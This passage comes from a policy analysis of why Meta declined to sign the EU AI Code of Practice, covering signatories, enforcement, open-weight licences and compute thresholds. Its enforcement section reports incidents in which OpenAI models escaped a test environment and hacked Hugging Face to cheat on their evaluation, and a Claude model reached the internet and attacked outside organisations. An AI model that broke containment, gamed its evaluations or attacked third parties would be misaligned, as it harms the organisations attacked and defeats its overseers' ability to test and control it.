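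In its Model Report, Meta would also have to show the AI Office how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. That comparison is especially important if Meta publishes the weights, because users could then remove some of the safeguards.

If Meta can't reduce the risk and shelves the model, the difference between the two documents shrinks. A company has to submit a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. The AI Office would know the model existed, because the Act requires notification once training passes the compute threshold, and the Office could ask for Meta's records of key decisions. But it wouldn't automatically learn about the 35%.

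Suppose Meta then releases the safer version, and in August researchers find an easy way around the safeguards. Meta had said only that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" after revising its framework. A signatory would have to reassess the model within a reasonable time and send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it. If the risk was no longer acceptable, the signatory would have to restrict or withdraw the model, as far as it still could.

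### What would have cost Meta most

Testing for loss of control and manipulation would have taken the most work. Meta would have had to develop risk scenarios, risk tiers and tests for each, using immature methods, and repeat the tests as its models improved. Outside evaluation would have added about a month of testing for a frontier model, though some of it could have run alongside Meta's own tests. Meta could easily have afforded this, but it would have had more trouble finding the time and qualified people, particularly while trying to catch up with its rivals.

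Meta had already promised to withhold a model that significantly helped with a cyber, chemical or biological attack, so signing would have placed only limited new restrictions on its releases. The chapter would have added a safety margin and more risks that could block a release. It would also have made it harder for Meta to reinterpret its own thresholds when a model came close to one, which is when a company has the strongest reason to do so.

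The largest burden would have been disclosure, mostly through the Model Report. For every frontier release, Meta would have had to give a regulator its test results, its reasoning and its plans for the next six months. A non-signatory may have to hand over much of the same information if the Commission asks, but it can choose how to present its case and needn't follow the chapter's format or timetable. Even a company confident in its safety work might object to the report, because it would reveal commercial plans and give the Commission a detailed record to use against the company. A company that wasn't sure its decisions would look good in writing had an even stronger reason to refuse.

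## How Meta compares with developers that signed

Meta's main American rivals faced the same disclosure requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Their signatures make it hard to argue that no frontier developer could reasonably accept the safety chapter. They are weaker evidence that Meta was less careful about safety, because several signatories had safety frameworks no better than Meta's.

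### Who signed and who didn't

Google announced on 30 July 2025 that it would sign the Code. According to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025), it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and did not opt out of any measure. PPC Land's *Google commits to EU AI Code amid compliance concerns* also lists Microsoft among the companies that already supported the Code. xAI made its announcement at about the same time. Google and xAI both committed after Meta had refused, so neither would have been the only company to refuse.

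The European Commission's September 2026 list of 21 full signatories also includes IBM, Cohere, ServiceNow and WRITER, and European developers such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA and Pleias. Most of these companies are poor comparisons for Meta. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so signing it places almost no burden on a small developer. Meta is better compared with the few companies that build the largest models.

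The list of signatories has also shrunk. In April 2026 the European Commission named 28 full signatories. By September, eight small firms, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had been added. On its page, the Commission gives no reason for the changes. No large developer left, even though signatories may withdraw at any time and the Commission has had the power to fine them since August.

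Apple and Nvidia haven't signed either, and neither have Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three of China's leading developers. The three Chinese companies are known for publishing model weights, but their absence doesn't show that the Code suits open developers badly. A Chinese company may have other reasons for not wanting to send a European regulator its test results and its plans for the next six months.

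### The signatories' reservations

Several companies that signed had complaints that overlapped with Meta's.

| Company | What it objected to or asked for | What it signed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, exposure of trade secrets | Everything |
| xAI | Copyright provisions, and other requirements it thought harmful to innovation | The safety chapter |
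| Mistral | A two-year pause in key obligations of the Act | Everything |
| Meta | Legal uncertainty, measures beyond the Act, harm to European AI; also a pause | Nothing |

Google's complaints come closest to Meta's. Emirates 24/7's *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* reports that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, singled out departures from EU copyright law and steps that slow approvals. The first complaint is a version of Kaplan's charge that the Code exceeds the law, but Google named the area of law. Google also worried about trade secrets, a concern that could apply to the Model Report.

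Google judged the final text more favourably than Meta did. In its announcement, Google wrote that the Code had come closer to supporting Europe's economic goals "than where it began". It signed in the hope that the Code "as applied" would give Europeans access to good AI tools, which depends on how the Commission uses the Code. Meta's Kaplan acknowledged no improvement between the draft he had called unworkable in February and the text he rejected in July. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes him as saying that Meta had "carefully reviewed" the final version.

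xAI was blunter than Google. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), it called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach" and said that parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* described both companies as having "strong reservations". Yet xAI said that it supported AI safety, and it signed the chapter with the most demanding commitments.

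xAI's choice is awkward for the legal explanation of Meta's refusal, because xAI objected to the copyright provisions and still signed the safety chapter. Its announcement came after Meta's, so Meta may not have expected the Commission to welcome a partial signature. That excuse expired within two weeks, and Meta has had more than a year since then to follow xAI's example.

But a signature can be weak evidence of a company's safety practices. xAI signed only weeks after it released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can sign the safety chapter because it already does most of what the chapter requires, because it intends to start, or because it expects lenient enforcement. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applies, since the Model Reports that would help are confidential.

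Signing also gives a company some influence over how the Commission applies the Code. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which aims to have the Code applied coherently. A company worried about vague terms such as "state of the art" has a reason to want to join. Meta's German subsidiary is lobbying for a revision of the Code from outside the taskforce. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, though, it couldn't be sure how useful such a group would be.

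These companies don't all gain the same amount from signing, which weakens the comparison. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent computing power and AI models to European businesses. Many of those customers have their own duties under the Act, and a supplier that has signed the Code is easier to justify to a compliance department. Meta makes its money from advertising and in 2025 gave its main models away, so signing would have won it fewer customers. On this view, Meta could have shared Google's exact opinion of the Code and still decided differently.

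I think this explains only part of the difference, because Google also earns most of its revenue from advertising, and OpenAI had a large consumer business when it signed. The argument has also become weaker as Meta's business has changed. Developers can now pay to use Meta's most capable model, Muse Wonder, through a programming interface, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Meta now has business customers to reassure, but it still hasn't signed.

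### What Mistral's signature shows

Mistral is the best test of whether openness made the Code unacceptable, because it publishes the weights of many of its models, as Meta did. It signed all three chapters even though it shared Meta's wish for delay and had signed the European companies' letter asking for a two-year pause.

So a company could publish weights, lobby for a pause and sign the Code in the same month. Mistral evidently didn't think the Code would prevent it from releasing open models, or that signing was a concession that would undermine its case for a pause. Meta might have refused even the transparency chapter partly for fear of making such a concession.

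Whether Mistral's signature shows that the *safety* chapter is workable for open developers depends on whether its models cross the threshold for systemic risk. Take Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024 with 123 billion parameters, whose weights people can download for research. Under the Commission's approximation for dense models, it would reach 10^25 FLOP at

D = 10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.23 × 10^11) ≈ 1.36 × 10^13

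or about 13.6 trillion tokens of training text. Mistral hasn't published how many it used. That is a plausible amount for a large model of that period, so Mistral Large 2 could lie on either side of the line.

Meta had already published the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters, and training it on 15 trillion tokens had put it well over the threshold. If Meta planned to keep publishing the weights of its largest models, it could expect the safety chapter to apply to all of them, whereas Mistral may have expected it to apply rarely. No signatory closely matched a company that published the weights of its most powerful models and planned to keep doing so. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but keeps its strongest models closed, and Anthropic doesn't publish weights at all.

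Mistral also had reasons to sign that Meta lacked. It is a European company that competes for European customers partly by being European, and refusing to sign would have clashed with that. Meta's leaders had aligned themselves with a US administration that was hostile to European technology rules. Mistral's signature is therefore strong evidence against the claim that the Code is incompatible with open release in general, but only weak evidence against the narrower claim that the safety chapter was a poor fit for the open release of frontier models.

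### Outside ratings of safety practice

Outside ratings differ on whether Meta ranks below the companies that signed. A lower ranking might be expected if Meta refused because it was less willing than its rivals to manage catastrophic risks.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades companies on evidence about areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and openness. In the July 2025 edition, Meta and xAI each received a D. The top three companies were Anthropic (C+), OpenAI (C) and Google DeepMind (C-), all of which signed the Code in full. Meta received another D in December 2025.

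Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work with SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, assessed Meta more favourably. In their study of twelve companies' safety frameworks, Meta scored 21% and ranked fourth. The Commission later listed six of the twelve companies as full signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only three companies scored higher than Meta, so at least three of those six did no better. The quality of the written frameworks alone therefore doesn't explain why these companies signed and Meta didn't.

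The two ratings differ partly because Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored what companies had promised in their frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's panel also considered what companies did, such as the testing they reported and the research they published. Meta had a comparatively good framework, but it may have done worse with the panel because there was little evidence that it followed that framework. The panel's grades are a matter of judgement, though, and the reasons behind them can be hard to separate.

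Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks. They gave no points for signing the Code, which would have made the comparison circular. But many of their criteria resemble the Code's commitments, including outside review, board oversight and protection for whistleblowers. Meta's zeros on those criteria are therefore the same gaps found by comparing its framework with the Code's safety chapter, so they shouldn't be counted twice.

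The risk of circularity is greater for the AI Safety Index, because its graders also consider how companies engage with proposed regulation. The institute published the July 2025 grade before Kaplan's post, so that grade doesn't reflect the refusal, but it may reflect Meta's public opposition to the draft since February. Later grades, including Meta's D in December 2025, may partly reflect the refusal itself, so they aren't independent evidence of why Meta refused.

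Both ratings also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Scores were low throughout, and the best company in one index earned only a C+. The difference between signing and not signing looks small compared with how much every company still has to improve.

### OpenAI's account of how it follows the Code

At the end of July 2026, just before the Commission's powers took effect, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, OpenAI said its governance is based on tests before release, system cards, a network of outside red-teamers who try to make its models misbehave, and its Model Spec, a public description of how the models should behave.

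OpenAI did all of these things before the Code existed. If its account is representative, signing meant organising and extending its existing practices more than inventing new ones, which helps explain why it signed so readily. Meta would have started from a similar position on testing, since it too published model cards and tested for dangerous capabilities. The account doesn't cover how OpenAI meets the commitments that were new to the whole industry, such as the safety margin or non-interference with outside evaluators. OpenAI also wrote the account itself, and published it in the same month that it disclosed a serious failure of containment.

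### Enforcement since August 2026

That July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet so they could cheat on their own evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies had signed the safety chapter, which requires them to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

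| Date in 2026 | What the Commission did |
|---|---|
| 24 August | Sent its first formal requests for information under the Act |
| 9 October | Convened its scientific panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents |
| 14 October | Described the requests in a speech; Euronews named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients |
| November | Asked both companies for more details |
| Early December | Prepared formal investigations of both, according to Bloomberg |

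The August requests contained questions for general-purpose model providers, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects a company either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the AI Office does assess every provider against those chapters, Meta's refusal to sign has not exempted it from the Code's standard.

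Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. On security, she wanted to know how companies keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders. External evaluation, on which Meta had its best legal argument against the Code, was among the first things the Commission asked about.

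OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. Citing a Euronews report, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found them insufficient. By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response, according to Uuk. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

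*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still only assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Signing the Code has therefore not protected either company from scrutiny. The Commission has promised to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, which may even lead it to ask more pointed questions, because it can compare their written commitments with what happened.

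It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Luca Bertuzzi raised the question in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), because the Act exempts research before a model reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A critic of the Code's development measures could also point to this tension between Article 2(8) and Article 55. But the dispute is about the Act, so Meta would be subject to the outcome whether or not it had signed the Code.

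### A small regulator

The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan counts 36 in the unit that evaluates models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The two counts for the unit probably differ because they were made at different times or with different definitions of the unit.

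Axel Voss, one of the MEPs who called the Code too weak in 2025, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. In November, three campaign groups, joined by two MEPs and several researchers, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what companies report, because the most demanding duties rely on the companies' own declarations.

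Because it has so few staff, the AI Office will start with incidents that have made headlines. The Commission said that non-signatories might receive more requests than signatories, but the public record so far suggests that a serious accident attracts far more attention than declining to sign.

### Has the Commission questioned Meta?

By early December 2026, no request to Meta under the AI Act or investigation of the company had become public. In August, Euractiv asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

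This silence has several possible explanations. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients, and she said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them in the preceding months. Meta may have received a request, since neither side had to announce one. If it didn't, it may have satisfied the AI Office informally, or the AI Office may not have sent it a request yet. The recipients were developers of the "most advanced" models, and Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, so Meta would be a natural candidate for at least a later round of requests.

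The Commission also sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. Only 21 companies are listed as signatories of the copyright chapter, so even if all of them received questions, roughly ten recipients had not signed it. The AI Office is therefore using its powers on non-signatories, but no public information shows whether Meta received questions.

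One action against Meta does concern AI, but it falls under competition law and has no bearing on whether Meta manages systemic risk properly. The Commission ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp for other companies' AI assistants, after Meta banned them and then introduced fees. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* describes the reason as serious and irreparable harm to the market for such assistants.

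Meta has so far faced no visible consequences for refusing to sign, which fits the view that refusal was a low-risk choice in 2025. But the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and the lack of public action doesn't mean it has found Meta's alternative measures adequate. The lack of action also doesn't show what Meta intended, because Meta couldn't have known in July 2025 that the Commission would be occupied first with its rivals' accidents.

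## Meta's open releases and the Act's open-source exemption

The AI Act places fewer obligations on developers that release their models openly, as Meta had done with Llama. This open-source exemption gave Meta little reason to refuse the Code, because it removes only some paperwork and Llama 4's licence doesn't appear to qualify for it. Signing wouldn't have removed the exemption either, because it comes from the Act. Openness is a stronger argument against the Code's safety chapter, because a developer can't monitor, repair or recall a model on other people's computers.

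### What the exemption lifts

A provider that qualifies doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the AI Office or explain the model to companies that build on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a third exemption, from the requirement that a provider outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. That exemption is of little use to Meta, which names its Irish company as the provider in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the Muse Spark model.

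The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models help research and innovation, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about the training data or how the developer handled copyright, so the copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

The exemption ends once a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The provider must then supply all the documentation, whatever the model's licence, and meet the safety duties in Article 55. This limit makes sense because publishing a model may help outsiders discover that it is dangerous, but it doesn't make the model any safer, and it gives attackers a copy.

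### Llama 4's licence

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission allows licences to require users to credit the developer or pass the model on under the same terms, and to place proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. It rules out research-only licences, separate licences for particular commercial uses, and limits based on how many users a company has.

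Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out to ask for a licence, which Meta can refuse. Few companies are that large, but the Commission objects to limits based on user numbers, and its guidelines make no exception for a high threshold. Anyone who distributes a model improved using Llama 4 or its outputs must also begin that model's name with "Llama", which goes further than ordinary attribution.

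Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) withholds the licence to any multimodal Llama 4 model from people who live in the EU and companies based there. A multimodal model handles images as well as text. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) describes both models Meta released, Scout and Maverick, as natively multimodal, so the restriction covers both. Companies based in the EU therefore may not build products with Llama 4, although people there may use finished products that contain it.

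The Commission says that even reasonable security checks on who may download a model must not discriminate unfairly by country of origin, so a licence that excludes the whole EU is hard to call open under EU law. In April 2025, Meta published the policy that barred European companies from building on its newest open models. Three months later, Kaplan warned that the Code would stunt European companies that wanted to build on frontier models. Meta may have excluded them because of European regulation, which would fit Kaplan's general complaint, but it gave no reason in the policy.

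### The Muse licences

Meta's two open models from 2026 have different licences. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, in August under Apache 2.0, according to its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that doesn't limit commercial use or who may use the model, so Glimmer should qualify for the exemption if it doesn't carry systemic risk.

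The larger model is less likely to qualify. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced Meta's own Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. If other developers have to pay or ask permission, the Commission would treat that as charging for the model, which rules out the exemption. The announcement mentions no restriction on Europeans, and the Dutch company Nebius is among those hosting the model.

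Mixpeek, a company that sells search tools, describes the weights as "gated" on Hugging Face. Gating usually requires people to share contact details before they can download a model. The Commission allows developers to check users for security, but it treats collecting personal data for any other purpose like charging a price.

Two news reports presented Muse Spark Open as a good fit for the exemption. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, wrote that the exemption is built around the split between an open second-best model and a closed flagship. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, also thought the strategy matched the Act. Both were right that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, but being second-best isn't enough for a model to qualify. It must also have a free licence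 and stay out of the systemic-risk category, and Muse Spark Open may fall into that category.

### Which models cross the threshold

The Commission's formula for dense models, 6 × parameters × training tokens, applies directly to Llama 3.1 405B. Llama 4 and Muse Spark Open use only some of their parameters to process each token, so counting all of them would overstate the computation. Counting only the active parameters is a reasonable adaptation, because the Commission's more general method counts the operations a model actually performs in training.

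| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (never released) | 288 billion | over 30 trillion | over 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
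| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | unknown | crosses at 56 trillion tokens |
| Muse Spark Open | 42 billion | unknown | crosses at 40 trillion tokens |

Whether Scout exceeds the threshold depends on which parameters are counted. Using all 109 billion in the formula would give an estimate of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on hardware, which multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. In Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, the model card, the company lists the token counts for Scout and Maverick, and Meta also reports that Scout took 5 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. In its own worked example for that chip, the Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. For Scout that gives

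C ≈ 5 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP

which is more than double the first estimate and only just under the threshold. The assumed utilisation may be too high for this type of model. While training Behemoth, Meta achieved 390 trillion operations per second on each chip, and at that speed Scout's total would be about 7 × 10^24. Scout is probably below the threshold, but less comfortably than the simple formula suggests. The Commission also lets providers be off by 30%, which is enough to carry an estimate of 8.9 × 10^24 over the line.

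### Distillation and later training

Distillation means training one model to imitate another, usually larger, "parent" model. The European Commission doesn't count the computing used to train the parent, so a small model can gain some of a very large model's abilities and stay under the threshold. Glimmer, which Meta distilled from Muse Spark, benefits from this rule.

The rule is less generous than it first looks, because providers must count the computing they use to generate training data that isn't public, including any data they discard. Maverick shows how much this could matter. According to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta "co-distilled" it on outputs from Behemoth. Producing an output takes about two operations per active parameter per token. If Meta had run all of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens through Behemoth for this purpose alone, the cost would have been

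2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

and Maverick might have crossed the threshold because of its parent's work. But co-distillation normally means training the two models side by side, so most of this computing was probably part of Behemoth's own training, which Meta could leave out. The guidelines don't settle how to divide the work when one calculation trains both models.

In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the same company later develops from that run is still the same model. If Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 all came from one pre-training run, the Commission would treat them as a single model and add up their training compute. Meta seems to follow this approach, because it dates Muse Spark's arrival on the EU market to 8 April 2026 but lists training data from as late as June.

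That training summary also gives a hint about how much compute Meta used to train Muse Spark Open, which it calls the open-weight version of Muse Spark. Muse Spark's training data included more than 30 trillion tokens, with more than 10 trillion in each of three categories: text, images and video, and audio. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on the same amount, the formula gives at least 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about three quarters of the threshold. Another 10 trillion tokens would put it over the threshold, so the model could easily be on either side.

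Meta could also argue that a model over the threshold doesn't match the most advanced ones, a standard the European Commission expects to rise as the technology improves. Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, and Meta has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, when it will be far behind the frontier. Meta could make a similar argument for Muse Spark Open, since the company says Muse Wonder is better. This argument is a more plausible legal advantage of publishing second-best models than the open-source exemption is. But all the duties apply while the Commission considers it.

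### Which duties are hard once the weights are public

If an open model carries systemic risk, its developer has much less control in managing that risk than a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) asks signatories to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software a model may become part of and the computing power available to run it. The developer of a closed model decides much of this itself, but Muse Spark Open can run on seven hosting platforms that Meta names, or at home on two Mac Studio desktop computers.

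A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and report it, and Meta could make such reports a condition of its licence. Nobody can see what a person does with a model on their own desktop, but several of the monitoring methods suggested in the chapter don't depend on seeing this.

Withdrawing an open model is the hardest duty to meet. If researchers discovered six months after a release that a model could help people make a biological weapon, Meta could delete its own copy and ask Hugging Face and the hosting companies to do the same, but it couldn't reach the copies that people had already downloaded. It might not even be able to demand their deletion, because the Llama 4 licence lets Meta terminate the agreement, and so require deletion, only if the user has broken its terms. The chapter makes some allowance for this, as signatories commit to restricting or withdrawing a model only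 as far as they can.

Other people can also remove an open model's safeguards. Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model showed strong safeguards in the risk categories Meta measured. Meta also encourages developers to customise the model with further training, which can undo the safety training. This makes the chapter's safety margin more demanding for an open model, since the original developer can't add a better filter later.

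The chapter is most lenient about the security of weights, because it stops requiring developers to protect them once they are published. After Muse Spark Open became available to download, the chapter would no longer have required Meta to protect that model's weights or those of any less capable model. Before publication, Meta would have had to protect the weights to the same standard as a closed developer.

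Meta can't escape most of these difficulties by refusing to sign, because the European Commission applies the Act's safety duties to all models with systemic risk, including open ones. But refusing leaves Meta freer to argue about what counts as adequate mitigation when a released model can't be withdrawn. That freedom could have been valuable to a company planning to publish its largest models.

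### What Meta released, and where

Meta had not committed permanently to open models. According to *Llama 4*, a set of technical notes on the model family, Meta abandoned Behemoth, its largest Llama model, because of poor performance. It then rebuilt its AI division as Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose first model was closed.

| Date | Model or product | Weights | Availability in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
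| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open | No licence for people or companies based there |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | From the same day |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | No limits in the licence |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | Unclear |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Hosted by Nebius, among others |
| 7 December 2026 | Muse, a personal agent | A service | Available in several countries |

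Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the closed release a clean break from Llama, though Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include new open-source models. Muse Spark ranked fourth on a leading AI performance index, according to *Life After Llama*, and people could use it for free through Meta's website and app. In September, Meta still hadn't decided whether to publish the weights of version 1.3, but it still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

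Meta has brought several closed products to Europe without signing the Code. It placed Muse Image on the EU market on 7 July 2026, after Muse Spark. Its personal agent, Muse, came later and runs on a separate virtual machine for each user, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) reports that the agent started in the United States on 8 September, reached the United Kingdom in November, and was available in Germany, Romania and other EU countries by 7 December. Meta announced the EU launch that day in *Meet Muse* (2026).

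It is harder to tell whether Muse Wonder has reached the EU. Constantin reported that it would power the agent's paid tier, but iTouch.hu writes that the agent runs on Muse Spark and that Meta hasn't confirmed European subscription prices.

All these models came out after 2 August 2025, so the duties for general-purpose models applied to them immediately. Meta has published the required training summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Glimmer. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a set of ratings from an Irish research group, gives all three the same grades, C and D+. On this duty, Meta did about as well as Microsoft, which signed the Code and received a C+ and a D for one model and a D and an F for another.

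### Wang and Zuckerberg on openness

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the new policy explicit when Muse Spark Open came out. Constantin quotes him as saying that Meta will "generally not open-source our most powerful models", for reasons of "both safety and capabilities". Wang didn't blame European regulation. The safety reason fits what Meta wrote in February 2025, when it accepted that it should withhold a model that was too dangerous. "Capabilities" could mean that Meta doesn't want to give its best technology to competitors, especially now that it sells access to Muse Wonder.

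He still expects open models to run most of the world's AI, and wants those models to be American. Kitson adds that he expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this. Meta therefore now has a strategic reason to publish good models, though not necessarily its best ones.

Zuckerberg's position on open weights is less clear. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he argues against concentrating superintelligence in a few institutions and calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety". This argument seems to support open weights, but he mainly proposes spreading the technology through services such as personal agents, tutors and creative tools. Billions of people would get free versions, and those who want more computing power would bid for it at auction. Meta could provide all of these services from its own servers and keep control of the model.

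In September Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it was "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. Constantin considers this nearly the opposite of Wang's policy. The two positions are compatible if Zuckerberg used "release" to mean letting people use a model, as Meta does with Muse Wonder, rather than publishing its weights. The essay supports that reading.

### What this shows about July 2025

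Meta may have been sincere about openness when it refused to sign, even though it later turned to closed models. At the time, its most recent models were open. It had published at least one model that was clearly over the threshold, Llama 3.1 405B, and had announced Behemoth. If it still hoped to publish Behemoth or a successor that summer, it had reason to worry about the safety chapter, because signing would have meant justifying an irreversible release to the AI Office in advance.

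Meta's worry about open-source models was narrower than its complaints suggested. Its newest models, Scout and Maverick, were probably below the threshold, so the chapter wouldn't have applied to them unless the Commission had designated them. Meta had already declined to license them to European developers. That left only the possible open release of very large models to protect, and even that was in doubt in Europe, because Behemoth belonged to a family that Meta wasn't licensing to Europeans.

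Since April 2026, Meta's flagship models have been closed, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, so openness can't explain why Meta still won't apply the chapter to Muse Wonder. Openness may still be a reason not to sign at all, because a signature would cover all of Meta's models with systemic risk, perhaps including Muse Spark Open. Mistral is a useful test of how serious that problem is, because it signed and still releases open models. Kitson reports that Mistral has released Large 4, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. If Large 4 is over the threshold, at least one company is publishing very large models while bound by the chapter.

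Meta's move away from open releases shows that it would give up openness when its interests or its view of the risks changed. The new lab was less than a year old when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, so Meta was already reorganising its AI work around the time it refused to sign the Code. The people making that decision may not have known whether Meta's next large model would be open. That uncertainty could have made them reluctant to accept rules that would restrict an open release, but it also makes it less likely that they refused mainly to protect one.

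## How Meta's 2026 frameworks measure against the same chapter

In 2026 Meta adopted much of the safety chapter without signing it. Its second safety framework, dated 7 April, adds loss of control to the risks it covers. It also commits Meta to a public report on each frontier model and names the officials who approve releases. But Meta still leaves out large-scale manipulation, decides for itself when to involve outside evaluators, and sets no deadline for reporting incidents. The additions match a new California law more closely than they match the Code, though some of the wording seems to come from the Code.

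### A lower threshold for dangerous models

Under the framework in force in July 2025, a model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. In version 2, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, Meta mainly uses a lower test of whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome.

The 2025 definitions had no clear place for a model that wasn't the only one to enable break-ins but made them much more likely to succeed than a rival's model did. Version 2 counts such a model as a material factor, so the risk is rated high. The rating probably stays high even if the rival's model is just as good, because Meta now compares the cost and time of a cyberattack with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But in Meta's uplift studies, the comparison group still has access to existing AI models,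 so a rival's release can make a new model look less dangerous.

Meta also widened the range of models its framework covers. The old glossary covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones, which might have excluded Muse Spark because it trailed its rivals on several tests of dangerous capabilities. Version 2 covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's existing ones in a catastrophic risk area, and any model trained with at least 10^26 operations.

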